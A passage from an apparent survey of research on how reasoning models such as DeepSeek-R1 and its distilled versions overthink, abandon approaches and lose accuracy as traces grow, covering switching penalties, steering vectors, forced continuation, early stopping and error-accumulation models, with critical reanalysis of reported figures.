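Two later methods try to discourage bad switches without discouraging good ones. *SmartSwitch* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) monitors the trace for phrases such as "alternatively". When one appears, a process reward model (a separate model trained to score reasoning steps) rates the thought that the reasoning model is about to leave. If the rating is above 0.7, the system goes back to the end of that thought, uses an inserted sentence to tell the reasoning model that the idea is promising and urge it to pursue it, and lets it continue. The system does this at most three times per problem.

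Zhang and colleagues reported gains of 4.1 to 11.2 points on the 2024 AIME for four distilled R1 models and 7.2 points for QwQ-32B, the successor to QwQ-32B-Preview. On the smallest distilled model, the switching penalty gained 2.4 points and SmartSwitch 11.1. However, their own test of the threshold undermines these results:

| Model | No intervention | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
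| Distilled R1, Qwen 1.5B | 28.9% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Distilled R1, Qwen 7B | 55.5% | 66.7% | 53.3% | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| Distilled R1, Qwen 14B | 69.7% | 76.7% | 66.7% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Distilled R1, Qwen 32B | 72.6% | 76.7% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 79.5% | 86.7% | 73.3% | 73.3% | 73.3% |

Clear gains appear only at a threshold of 0.70. At the neighbouring thresholds, the four larger models did worse than with no intervention in 10 of 12 cases. There is no good reason why moving the threshold by 0.01 should change accuracy by 7 to 23 points in five models. The scores with intervention also all correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 30 (40.0% is 12 and 76.7% is 23). Zhang and colleagues describe averaging over 32 answers per problem, which would almost never produce whole numbers throughout a table, so these scores look like single passes through a short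 test. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the gains were 0.6 to 2.0 points, a more believable estimate.

In *SteadyThought*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a better way to identify promising thoughts. They split a model's traces at switching phrases and where the model's next-token predictions were unusually uncertain on both sides of a paragraph break. They then gave the same model the question and one thought, without the correct answer, and made words like "wait" and "but" almost impossible to choose, so it had to continue in one direction. A thought counted as promising if the model reached the right answer from it. This avoids relying on a generous judge, but a right answer doesn't prove that the thought helped, since the model might have solved the problem without it.

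They trained the models on pairs of texts, favouring these direct continuations over what the model had originally written after abandoning the thought. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 27.5% to 30.8% for the smallest distilled R1 model and from 60.4% to 64.6% for the 14-billion-parameter one, which is eight and ten more correct answers out of 240. Across three mathematics sets and one coding set, four models gained 1.9 to 4.0 percentage points in accuracy and used 19% to 35% fewer tokens. The favoured continuations were usually much shorter than the rejected ones, so the training may have taught brevity as well as persistence.

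Peng and colleagues also tested whether their models could still abandon a bad start after the new training. They collected answers whose first thought another model had judged wrong, and made each model continue from that thought. After training, the recovery rate rose from 13.2% to 20.3% for the smallest distilled model and from 23.5% to 26.6% for a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters. The training evidently didn't force models to stay with their first thought.

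The same study reran the original switching penalty on all four models. Average accuracy rose by 0.05 to 1.75 points, and length hardly changed. On the 2024 AIME, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 58.3% with the penalty and 62.1% without it. These results are consistent with the small gain on R1 and suggest that the first result on QwQ was unusually favourable.

### What abandonment costs

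Even if selective methods help a little, we can't infer from them how often abandoning an approach turns a solvable problem into a wrong answer. Counting phrases is a poor way to measure this. In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) searched the traces of small Nemotron reasoning models for signs of abandonment such as "dead end" and "let me try another". They found 4.1 to 4.3 times as many in wrong traces as in right ones, and called this the strongest individual predictor of failure.

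Wrong traces are longer than right ones, so they contain more of almost any phrase. When Lee and colleagues grouped 960 traces by length and counted signs of abandonment per 100 words, the rate was below 0.08 in both right and wrong traces. Recalculating the same numbers was a much clearer sign of a wrong trace. In the shortest group, it occurred 14.6 times per 100 words in wrong traces and 4.9 times in right ones.

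In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) drew 16 traces per question from each of ten models, including R1 and two of its distilled versions. Instead of counting phrases, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each trace into a graph of steps, with failed or abandoned attempts marked. To control for difficulty, they compared traces of the same question. In all ten models, on both mathematics and science questions, traces with a larger share of steps in failed branches were more often wrong. This share predicted errors more consistently than length did.

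This could still mean either that models abandon good ideas or that they have too many bad ones. An experiment by Feng and colleagues favours the second reading. Deleting the failed branches from wrong traces raised accuracy substantially, and they concluded that a failed attempt keeps biasing the model after it moves on. If the main problem were abandoned good ideas, deleting them should not help.

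The most direct test is *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which gave Qwen3-8B logic puzzles, planning tasks and the 24 Game, where the player combines given numbers to make 24. A language model translated each step of the trace into a formal move, and a program tracked every branch and calculated whether it could still lead to a correct solution. If the translation is accurate, this gives an exact answer instead of a judge's opinion.

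Wang and colleagues' method looks for switching words to detect when a model changes approach. Half of the switches it would flag left an approach that was already a dead end. Penalizing those words therefore blocks sensible switches about as often as premature ones, which may explain the penalty's weak results.

Li and colleagues also compared traces of the same length on the same task. Abandoning a viable branch hardly changed the odds of a wrong answer (odds ratio 1.07, where 1 means no difference). It mainly wasted time. After leaving a viable branch, the model typically spent about a fifth of the whole trace elsewhere before returning to it, if it returned at all, and usually still reached the answer. Steps that didn't follow from what the model had already established were much more damaging, with an odds ratio of 2.90.

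Abandoning a complete, correct solution did lead to failures. Between a sixth and a third of the failing traces contained such a solution, which the model then abandoned, and most of these traces ended with a wrong answer or ran out of tokens.

These findings come from one small model and from puzzles with limited possible moves, so they may not carry over to R1 on competition mathematics. Comparing traces of equal length also hides any harm that abandonment does by making traces longer. Human experts agreed with only 32% of the steps ARBOR flagged as underthinking, though it is hard to judge from reading a trace whether an approach is viable. Still, this is better evidence than the 70% figure, because the program's results don't rely on guesses about whether an abandoned idea could have worked.

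### Steering backtracking from inside the model

Researchers can also intervene before a switching word appears, by changing the model's activations, the lists of numbers with which each layer represents the text so far. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) averaged the activations of distilled R1 models around sentences where the model abandoned its approach for another, then subtracted the average over all their examples. This gave them a steering vector, a direction in the activations associated with backtracking. Adding the vector during generation made three distilled models backtrack more on 50 new tasks, and subtracting it made them backtrack less.

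A vector that increases backtracking can come from a model that doesn't backtrack. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran traces from DeepSeek's distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama through Llama-3.1-8B, the base model DeepSeek had built it on, and calculated a vector from the base model's activations. Adding this vector made the distilled model backtrack more but did not make the base model backtrack. DeepSeek's fine-tuning seems to have taught the model to respond in a new way to something it already represented.

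The vector worked best when Ward and colleagues took it from 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, and it didn't simply raise the chance of words like "wait". Some of what leads to a switch is therefore present before such a word appears, so a penalty on the word acts late in the process. But the vector's direction was also active in many places where the model didn't backtrack, so it is only part of the mechanism.

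Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, linked backtracking to confidence in three 32-billion-parameter models, including the R1-distilled Qwen. At each point where a model proposed an answer, they added a sentence asking it to rate its confidence from 0 to 9, then calculated a vector from the difference between high and low ratings. Adding the vector made the model less likely to continue with a word like "wait", and subtracting it made it more likely to.

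Adding a small amount of confidence from the first token shortened the distilled model's answers by 20.0% on average across five test sets and lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. On the 2026 AIME, the steered model got 60.8% right, compared with 63.3% unsteered, or three fewer correct answers out of 120. Cheng and colleagues suggest that adding confidence too early makes the model commit at steps where it ought to reconsider. Waiting 5,000 tokens before steering cut the average accuracy loss to 0.7 points, but the reduction in length also fell, to 10.4%. In this model, backtracking adds considerably to the length of answers but has little effect on accuracy in either direction.

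## Where R1's accuracy peaks as its reasoning grows

Repeated checking and abandoned approaches both make a trace longer, and neither reliably improves the answer. Marjanović and colleagues tested more generally whether R1's accuracy on a given problem keeps rising as the trace grows. They found that it often rises to a peak and then falls, and they called the best range of lengths the "sweet spot" of reasoning.

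### Fifty answers to every problem

In the AIME experiment outlined earlier, R1 wrote 50 traces of up to 32,000 tokens for each of the 30 problems, and the researchers calculated its accuracy in each of a problem's five length groups. On many problems, accuracy rose with length, peaked and then fell, though the pattern was stronger on some problems than on others. The researchers also combined the problems by rescaling trace lengths so that each problem's shortest trace was at 0 and its longest at 1. The combined curve showed the same pattern.

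A single problem's curve is weak evidence. Its 50 answers are split into five groups by length, an average of ten per group, and the shortest and longest groups may hold only a few. If R1's true accuracy were 50% at every length, the measured accuracy of a group of ten would typically be off by about 16 points by chance. With groups of equal size, the highest of the five would also fall in one of the three middle positions 60% of the time. The combined curve is more reliable because chance errors largely cancel over 30 problems.

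The researchers then gave R1 multiplications of increasing size, with 40 pairs of numbers at each size and six attempts per pair. R1 always multiplied numbers of up to six digits correctly, however long it reasoned, and almost always failed on numbers of more than twelve digits. With seven to eleven digits, accuracy rose as the reasoning got longer, peaked, and then fell considerably in the longest traces. The comparison combines traces from different pairs, and numbers with several zeros are easier to multiply, so part of the fall may be because harder pairs led to longer reasoning.

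*To Think or Not to Think* found the same division by difficulty in newer models. On questions that three small Qwen3 models solved between 25% and 75% of the time, accuracy peaked at or slightly below the average length of a correct answer. A best length therefore exists only for problems at the edge of what a model can do, and those problems change as models improve.

R1's wrong traces were also much longer on average than its right ones, on the AIME and on two easier mathematics sets. That comparison pools problems of different difficulty, but R1's distilled models show a similar gap when the problem is held fixed. In *ShorterBetter* (2025), the two smallest distilled Qwen models answered 150 competition-level and other mathematics problems ten times each. On problems with both right and wrong answers, the wrong ones were longer by 5,541 tokens for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5,910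 for the 7-billion one.

### What fills a long trace

Marjanović and colleagues read R1's traces by hand to see how it uses the extra tokens, and divided the text into four stages. R1 first restates the problem and what it has to find. In the "bloom cycle", it breaks the problem into parts and works through to a first answer. In the "reconstruction cycles", which often open with "Wait" or "Alternatively", it reconsiders its first attempt and may reach a different answer. It ends with a short final decision.

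GPT-4o marked these stages in 400 traces, following examples that the researchers had marked. The traces came from mathematics problems, questions with misleading background passages, grammatically confusing sentences and harmful requests. The restatement and the final decision each varied little in length between tasks, and most of the difference in trace length came from the reconstruction cycles. The bloom was usually the longest cycle. Later cycles tended to get shorter, with an occasional longer one, usually where R1 tried a new way of breaking up the problem.

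One trace shows how R1's reasoning cycles can contradict each other. The question asks how many ways eight people can sit at a round table if Pierre, Rosa and Thomas sit together. R1 first treats the three as a block, which gives 120 × 6 = 720, the right answer. It then fixes Pierre's seat and places the other two on either side of him, which gives 240 because it counts only the seatings with Pierre in the middle. R1 goes back and forth between the two figures, and by the twentieth cycle it has a third answer, 480.

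Marjanović and colleagues call this re-examination of earlier reasoning "rumination". It happens even on trivial problems. When asked how many bolts of fibre a robe needs if it takes two of blue and half that much white, R1 gets 3, then keeps reconsidering whether "half that much" could mean something else. R1 often writes that it is confident in an answer and then re-examines it anyway, so its stated confidence is a poor guide to when it will stop.

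The researchers measured rumination in two ways. One was the share of five-word sequences in a trace that repeat. The other was the variety of its vocabulary:

$$H_{\text{norm}}(T) = \frac{-\sum_{w} p(w)\log_2 p(w)}{\log_2 N}, \qquad p(w)=\frac{c(w)}{N}$$

Here N is the number of words in trace T and c(w) is how often word w appears. The numerator is the entropy of the word distribution, which is high when a trace uses many words about equally often and low when a few words make up most of it. On harder mathematics problems, R1 repeated more sequences and used a less varied vocabulary. Wrong traces also seemed to repeat more than right ones, though Marjanović and colleagues report only "some evidence" of this.

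Length alone could produce part of that result. A long text has more chances to repeat a phrase, and dividing by log₂ N does not fully correct the vocabulary measure for length. If the word distribution has an entropy of 8 bits, the score is 0.80 for a trace of 1,000 words and 0.62 for one of 8,000, although the longer trace is no more repetitive. However, rumination did not track length across the four tasks, so the measure can't be capturing only length.

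Feng and colleagues ran a better test of whether re-examination is associated with errors, because they compared traces of the same question. A language model labelled each passage as making progress or reviewing earlier work, and its labels matched human labels 90% of the time. In most of the ten models they tested, traces with more review were less often correct. On easier questions, though, DeepSeek's models sometimes did better with more review and longer traces, which fits the idea that checking helps when the first attempt is sound apart from slips.

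### Two ways to end up wrong

Marjanović and colleagues suggest that very long traces sometimes do badly because R1 never finds a workable approach and keeps trying until it gives up. Their example is an AIME problem about circles packed along the side of a triangle, whose answer is 197. R1 tries one formula after another, writes that it has been "struggling for hours", and submits 541, which it labels a guess.

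In the other, R1 finds the right answer and then replaces it with a wrong one. Asked to multiply 420,107,355 by 931,062,128, R1 reached the correct answer, 391,146,047,934,751,440. While checking, it redid the last step, adding 391,020,000,000,000,000 and 126,047,934,751,440, and misaligned the digits. Its final answer was 391,020,126,047,934,751,440, which is the first six digits of the first number followed by all of the second. That answer has 21 digits, but the product of two nine-digit numbers has at most 18.

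Stopping R1 earlier would preserve the right answer in cases where it finds one and then reasons its way to a wrong one. If R1 never finds a workable approach, stopping earlier would only save time, because the answer would be wrong at any length. Marjanović and colleagues don't report how often each case occurs.

Other work suggests that early mistakes account for much of a trace's length. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that most failures begin early in a trace, and that the model then writes many more passages that are individually plausible but rest on the original mistake. *LongReasonArena* (2025) describes failed traces that similarly move from one wrong answer to another and sometimes return to one already rejected. It is also not rare for a model to lose a right answer it had reached, at least in the puzzle traces that Li and colleagues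 studied.

### What sorting by natural length can show

Marjanović and colleagues claim that each problem has a best range of reasoning length and that traces beyond it do worse. They warn against reading this as evidence against test-time scaling, the idea that giving a model more reasoning improves its answers. A model may still solve a problem with a longer trace when a short one isn't enough.

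The caution should probably go further, because accuracy can fall with length even when extra reasoning helps. Suppose a model attempts one problem 100 times. In 60 attempts, it settles on an answer within 5,000 tokens, and 48 of these answers (80%) are right. In the other 40, it hasn't settled on an answer by then. If it had to answer immediately, it would be right in 4 of them, but if it can continue to 15,000 tokens, it is right in 16 (40%). The longer attempts are half as accurate as the shorter ones, yet a limit of 5,000 tokens would have lowered the total number of right answers from 64 to 52.

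This happens because a model tends to stop once it settles on an answer, so the long traces are mostly attempts that had already gone badly. The 32,000-token cap adds to the effect, because a trace cut off before answering would count as wrong and fall in the longest group, even if it might have reached the right answer with more tokens.

Sorting traces by their natural length therefore shows only that, on problems R1 sometimes solves, an unusually long trace is more likely to be wrong. Researchers have to set the length themselves to learn whether a shorter trace would have done better, and this part of the study did so only in a trial of token limits on grade-school problems.

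Two studies did intervene, but neither is conclusive. In the branch-deletion experiment mentioned earlier, Feng and colleagues truncated 80 of R1's wrong traces just after a failed branch and had R1 continue each one eight times. Deleting the first failed branch raised the share of continuations that reached the right answer from 20.9% to 29.4%, and deleting the last raised it from 9.7% to 23.8%. Replacing the branch with a short summary worked nearly as well, so most of the harm seems to come from the failed text itself rather than from the information that the attempt failed. But the experiment removed only failed attempts, so its results don't apply to long traces that are sound.

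*To Think or Not to Think* describes training a small Qwen3 model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, minus a penalty proportional to length. Traces got shorter, and accuracy improved on many of the questions that the original model had solved 25% to 50% of the time. However, the reward for right answers could have raised accuracy even if shorter traces didn't help. Grouping questions by the original model's scores also makes the gain harder to interpret, because some questions score low by bad luck and tend to score higher when retested, while some high-scoring questions tend to score lower. Accuracy on the easiest questions did fall slightly.

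As training on this reward continued, a larger Qwen3 model's traces first became shorter and then began to lengthen again, mainly because the incorrect ones got longer. Rewarding length instead produced longer traces, but the added text became increasingly repetitive later in training.

### The same test on Qwen3 and gpt-oss

When they revised the paper, Marjanović and colleagues repeated the length experiment on the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. For both models, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose and then fell as reasoning grew longer, and correct traces were again shorter on average than incorrect ones.

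On the easier MATH500 problems, Qwen3 followed the same stages as R1, with longer traces and a relatively longer bloom. The traces of gpt-oss were much shorter and lacked R1's repeated reconsideration. On a problem that required three values of a function and their sum, gpt-oss calculated the values, added them and stopped, while Qwen3 rechecked every value.

If gpt-oss also reasons this directly on the AIME, rumination can't be the general cause of the peak, because gpt-oss has a peak without it. A simpler explanation that fits all three models is that harder attempts take longer and fail more often. The researchers describe the experiment as a preliminary check, and it has the same limits as the original because they again sorted traces by the length the model happened to produce.

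### Asking R1 for a length

If R1 could reason to a requested length, researchers could set the length without interfering with its reasoning text. Marjanović and colleagues tested this on the 2024 AIME by requesting 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 or 32,000 tokens. The prompt told R1 to finish within 100 tokens of the target and to "take the budget very seriously".

R1 used about 8,000 tokens regardless of how many the prompt requested. Raising the request from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens lengthened the average response by about 20%, and raising it from 2,000 to 32,000 added only another 5%. Accuracy was unrelated to the requested length, as expected given how little the actual length changed. R1 mentioned the requested length in only one of the experiment's traces, and two other wordings of the prompt made no difference.

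R1 also avoided long outputs. When the researchers insisted on at least 30,000 words about nineteenth-century history, it concluded in its reasoning that this was impossible and planned a list of 20 events with short descriptions instead.

The likely cause is R1's training, which rewarded right answers in the right format and never rewarded keeping to a length. To test whether a model could learn to, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They added a third term to the reward that R1-Zero had received:

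$$R' = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{correct}} + \lambda R_{\text{length}}, \qquad \lambda = 1$$

In one version, the length term rewarded any response shorter than the budget, and the model learned to write very short responses that were of little use. In the other, it rewarded only responses within 100 tokens of the budget, a tolerance that the researchers tightened gradually from 600. This model kept to its budgets and sometimes commented on them in its traces. It was also the only model that solved more puzzles when given a larger budget. Longer reasoning helped in this case, but the model was small, the puzzle was simple, and accuracy stayed below that of the model trained without a length term.

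### An updated R1 that reasons for longer

DeepSeek's update to R1 gave longer responses and scored higher, in contrast to the falling half of the curve. The company released R1-0528 on 28 May 2025. It kept the 671-billion-parameter architecture and changed only the later stages of training, as the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) noted. DeepSeek's model card reports that the average response on the 2025 AIME grew from 12,000 tokens to 23,000, while accuracy rose from 70% to 87.5%. DeepSeek credits the gain to greater "thinking depth".

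Outside tests agree on the direction but found smaller changes. The research group Epoch AI ran both versions on a mock AIME and on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, and Artificial Analysis counted the tokens that each used on its whole set of tests:

| Measure | R1, January 2025 | R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 AIME, accuracy (DeepSeek) | 70% | 87.5% |
| 2025 AIME, tokens per question (DeepSeek) | 12,000 | 23,000 |
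| Mock AIME, accuracy (Epoch AI) | 53% | 66% |
| MATH level 5, accuracy (Epoch AI) | 93% | 97% |
| All Artificial Analysis tests, tokens | 71 million | 99 million |

The gain on the mock exam is less certain than it looks. In *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment*, the blogger thezvi quotes Epoch AI's margins of error as plus or minus 8 points for the January model and 5 for its successor, so the two ranges meet at 61%.

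R1-0528 is consistent with the sweet spot. Marjanović and colleagues compared traces from one fixed model, where a long trace usually means that something went wrong. DeepSeek compared two differently trained models, and the newer one writes longer traces even when nothing has gone wrong. The longer traces also may not have caused the gain. According to The Decoder, DeepSeek also used improved algorithms and more computing power, either of which could have improved each step of reasoning.

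The update rules out using the curve to set a length limit for the May version, R1-0528. A limit set at R1's best length on an AIME problem, as measured in January, might well have cut off useful reasoning. Average tokens per question can't show whether R1-0528's longest traces are also its least accurate.

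## Cutting reasoning short or forcing it to continue

Researchers can change where a reasoning trace ends to test whether extra reasoning makes R1's longer answers worse or merely accompanies attempts that had already gone wrong.

### Stopping R1 early on school problems

Marjanović and colleagues cut R1's reasoning short on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. They stopped its traces after 64, 256, 512, 768 or 1,024 tokens, inserted the closing marker and the words "The answer is", and let the model write 16 more tokens. They did not change traces that ended before the limit. Without a limit, R1 averaged 1,388 tokens per problem. A limit could remove nearly half of its output without substantially lowering accuracy.

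This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that, on the same problems, R1 first reached the right answer about halfway through its output. Cutting the output there mostly removes repetition. The test was also unlikely to detect cases where longer reasoning hurts accuracy, because R1 solves about 96% of these problems, which leaves few wrong answers that stopping earlier could correct.

The effect of a cut also depends on how much the model can write afterwards. In 16 tokens, R1 can do little more than state a number. Guan and colleagues allowed up to 4,096 tokens after each cut, and their mathematics prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. With its whole trace removed, the 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen solved 81.6% of MATH500 and 21.5% of the AIME, compared with 93.1% and 48.3% with full reasoning. The model presumably did some of the missing reasoning in its answer, so "no reasoning" means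 something different in the two studies.

### Forcing the model to go on

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, lengthened traces instead. They used three distilled R1 models (the Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and the Llama with 8 billion) on GSM8K, MATH500 and the 2024 AIME. Following the "Wait" half of budget forcing, they added the word each time a model tried to finish reasoning. Accuracy rose and then fell for all three models on all three tests. These are the results for the smallest model, with the average reasoning tokens in brackets:

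| Test set | Natural length | Best result with "Wait" | Longest traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.2% (385) | 87.3% (1,100) | 70.3% (15,980) |
| MATH500 | 83.2% (2,657) | about 84.7% (4,983) | 78.3% (16,109) |

Only the number of added "Wait"s changed, while the model and the questions stayed the same, so the intervention caused the fall, which sorting could not have shown. The intervention is crude, though, because the longest GSM8K traces were about 41 times as long as the model's own, and each "Wait" also suggests that the last answer was wrong. Repeated prompting to reconsider clearly harms a small model's answers, but the same might not happen when a model keeps reasoning on its own.

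Forcing a model to continue can also help at first. On GSM8K, the smallest model stopped after 385 tokens, when another 700 would have raised its accuracy by five points. Continuing may affect the accuracy of larger models less in either direction. The 32-billion-parameter distilled Qwen that Wu tested almost never changed its answer after "Wait", and Ghosal and colleagues tested nothing above 8 billion parameters.

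Ghosal and colleagues call the early gain an illusion. They suggest that each "Wait" scatters the model's answers more widely without improving its reasoning, and they illustrate this with answers on a number line. The model's answers follow one bell curve, and the reward for an answer follows another, centred on the right answer. The average reward is then

$$\bar{r} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi S}}\exp\left(-\frac{D^2}{2S}\right)$$

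where D is the distance between the two centres and S is the sum of the two variances (the squared widths of the curves). Setting the derivative to zero shows that the reward peaks at S = D². If the model's typical answer is far from the right one, more scatter raises the average reward until S reaches D². If the typical answer is already right, D is zero and any scatter lowers it.

To check this, they sampled several answers after each "Wait" and measured the entropy of those answers, which is higher when they vary more. On GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 at the natural length to 2.79 at 6,136 tokens. On MATH500, it rose from 0.02 to 0.12 while accuracy was still improving, then to 3.0 as accuracy fell.

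The answers do scatter, but this may be a symptom of another problem, since a model whose reasoning has drifted from the question will also give varied answers. A number line also represents a mathematics test poorly, because a nearly right answer earns nothing and a model that starts revising one number may switch to any other. The additional correct answers at 1,100 tokens still count, however the model reached them.

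Whatever the explanation, they found that with 16,000 tokens per GSM8K problem, a majority vote over several independent traces raised the smallest model's accuracy by 10.1 points over a single natural trace, while spending the same number of tokens on one trace forced to continue lowered it by 11.8. Other ways of choosing among complete traces also work. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that keeping the shortest of several answers beat a random pick by 2.2 to 15.7 points on average on mathematics tests.

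### Asking for the answer along the way

Several studies in 2026 cut a model's finished reasoning trace at successive points and made the model answer at each one. Because all the cuts come from the same attempt, a good or bad opening can't explain why the model does better at one cut than another, though it could explain a difference between separate answers.

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Thinking Past the Answer* to measure how often models reach a right answer and then reason their way to a wrong one. They split each trace at line breaks and, after every piece, inserted a sentence in which the model announces that it has suddenly got the answer. After a model had reached the right answer, they counted further reasoning as verbose overthinking if the final answer was still right and as harmful overthinking if it was wrong. Their harmful rate is the share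 of all questions that show harmful overthinking.

They worked mainly with models that reason about images. The rate ran from 3.9% for one model on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, to 23.3% for a model called R1-VL on MathVision, a set of visual mathematics problems. R1-VL comes from another group, not DeepSeek. Its results on two other sets show what the measure counts:

| R1-VL | No reasoning | Full trace | Right at some point |
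|---|---|---|---|
| MathVerse (mathematics) | 26.2% | 52.8% | 68.5% |
| AI2D (diagrams) | 79.6% | 80.3% | 88.1% |

The harmful rate is the difference between the last two columns, which gives 15.7% and 7.8%. On AI2D, answering after the full trace was hardly more accurate than answering immediately, yet the model reached the right answer at some point on many more questions than it finally got right. Some of those intermediate answers may have been lucky, because a model that wavers between four options will eventually name the right one. If its final answer is then wrong, the measure counts this as a right answer lost.

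Caldarella and colleagues reply that luck should matter most on multiple-choice questions. The harmful rate was 11% on those and 24% on questions with free-form answers. This counts against pure guessing, but the free-form questions may have been harder, and the rate can only be high where a model often ends up wrong. The team sorted 4,842 harmful traces by type of error. Most involved faulty logic or reconsidering what the image showed, and few involved arithmetic mistakes. Two other model families, Qwen3 and InternS1, showed the same behaviour on text-only questions.

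### How much of the loss is hindsight

Guan and colleagues compare each trace's best cut with its end, using 92,448 traces cut about every 256 tokens. Luck affects this comparison less because it uses 16 answers at every cut instead of one. The results are averages over four test sets: the AIME from 2024 to 2026, MATH500, GPQA and a set of programming problems.

| Model | Accuracy, full reasoning | Reasoning after the best cut | Accuracy lost (points) |
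|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled R1, Qwen 7B | 58.9% | 66.7% | 13.40 |
| Distilled R1, Qwen 14B | 67.2% | 64.8% | 9.50 |
| Distilled R1, Qwen 32B | 71.1% | 68.6% | 8.88 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 74.0% | 70.5% | 9.07 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 76.6% | 41.1% | 7.68 |
| Qwen3, 30B | 83.0% | 74.4% | 5.64 |

Taken at face value, the distilled 7-billion-parameter model would gain 13 points if it always stopped at the best point. But picking the best stopping point from noisy results inflates the measured loss from continuing past it. Suppose a trace doesn't help the model answer a four-option GPQA question, so it has a 25% chance of being right wherever it stops. The model's average-length trace has 23 places to stop. With 16 answers at each, the best of the 23 will typically show about 47% right. The measured loss would then be about 22 points, even though stopping earlier would not have helped. This may partly explain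 why the measured loss was so much larger on GPQA (17 points) than on the AIME (5 points), where a lucky guess is far less likely.

Guan and colleagues recalculated the average loss with fewer answers per cut. It was 11.07 points with 4 answers, 9.87 with 8, 9.34 with 12 and 9.03 with all 16. Chance error in an average is proportional to one over the square root of the number of samples, and these figures follow that pattern almost exactly. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of answers gives a loss of about 7 points, so sampling noise seems to account for roughly two of the nine points measured with all 16 answers.

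The remaining seven are still visible only in hindsight, because finding them takes the answer key. To see how much depends on this, Guan and colleagues calculated the best possible result for three kinds of stopping rule, against an accuracy of 72.3% for full traces:

| What the rule decides, with hindsight | Best possible accuracy | Share of tokens needed to match full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
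| For each question, full reasoning or none | about 73% | 71.4% |
| For each question, one token limit | about 76% | 35.0% |
| For each trace, its own stopping point | about 81% | 14.2% |

Choosing the best limit for each question would gain only about four points. The rest of the gain requires a separate decision for every trace, because two traces by the same model on the same question differed by an average of 20 percentage points in the share of reasoning that came after the best cut. The 76% is also more reliable than the 81%, since each limit's score is based on 16 traces and 256 answers and is therefore much less affected by chance.

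Picking the best cut in hindsight explains only part of the accuracy gap between that cut and the end of the trace. Across successive cuts, most later steps left accuracy unchanged, but among those that changed it, decreases became more common relative to increases as the traces went on. This pattern doesn't depend on picking a best cut, so accuracy does decline late in long traces, though by much less than that gap.

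### Stopping without the answer key

In practice, methods can use only the question or the reasoning so far to determine how much a model should reason. Guan and colleagues adapted one published method for each kind of rule. ThinkSwitcher predicts from the question whether reasoning will help, and Predictive Scheduling predicts a token limit for each question. ThinkBrake checks the model's next-token probabilities at the end of each step and stops the reasoning once the closing marker is nearly as likely as the most likely alternative. All three performed worse than their kind of rule could with hindsight.

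Caldarella and colleagues found that early stopping cut verbose overthinking by up to half but did not reduce harmful overthinking, in which a model abandons a right answer. This may be because the methods stop a model when it seems settled. That would save tokens when the model is repeating a right answer, but a model about to abandon one may look unsettled and be allowed to continue.

The survey by Hu and colleagues describes evidence that reasoning models represent internally whether an answer they have reached is correct, but do not reliably use this to stop. A method that could read this signal from the activations may come closer to the accuracy of an answer key than one that relies on the model's apparent confidence.

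### Why accuracy might fall

One explanation is that every step carries a risk of error. In *When More is Less*, Yuyang Wu and colleagues proposed that splitting a problem into more steps makes each step easier, but errors accumulate across them. In the simplest version of this account, as Guo, Wu and Yiu summarise it in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), the chance of an error in any one step is T/(NM), where T is the difficulty of the problem, N the number of steps and M the capability of the model.

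That formula alone would never produce a peak, since smaller steps would always help. A peak appears if each step also carries some fixed risk, however easy it is. As an illustration, take a problem with T/M = 0.5 and add a 1% chance of a slip at every step. The chance of getting every step right is

$$P(N) = \left[\left(1-\frac{0.5}{N}\right)\times 0.99\right]^N$$

This gives 50% for one step, 56% for four, 49% for 20 and 37% for 50. For a stronger model with T/M = 0.2, the best number of steps falls from four to two. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) also predicts, using a different argument, that the best length shrinks as models become more capable. R1-0528 used longer traces than the first R1 and scored higher, but this doesn't contradict the prediction, which concerns the best length for a problem and not the length a model uses.

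This account fits the "Wait" experiments fairly well. The first few prompts fix mistakes that are easy to find. After that, each further prompt has little left to fix and still carries a small risk of spoiling a right answer. The formula doesn't account for a model noticing a mistake and going back to fix it, so errors may accumulate more slowly than it implies.

Guo and colleagues instead trace the decline to attention. As a trace grows, they argue, attention spreads over more text and the model reads its own earlier results less reliably. The chance of an error therefore rises with each step:

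$$\varepsilon(d) = \varepsilon_0 + \gamma\frac{d}{L}, \qquad P(m) \le \exp\left(-m\varepsilon_0 - \frac{\gamma\,m(m+1)}{2L}\right)$$

Here ε(d) is the chance of an error at step d, ε₀ is its starting value, γ/L is how much it grows per step, and P(m) is the chance of m steps without an error. For GPT-4o, they fitted ε₀ = 0.02 and γ/L = 0.001. The formula gives 77% at 10 steps and 34% at 30, close to the measured 78% and 34%, although they chose the values to fit such results. If the chance of an error stayed at 0.02, the formula would give 55% at 30 steps.

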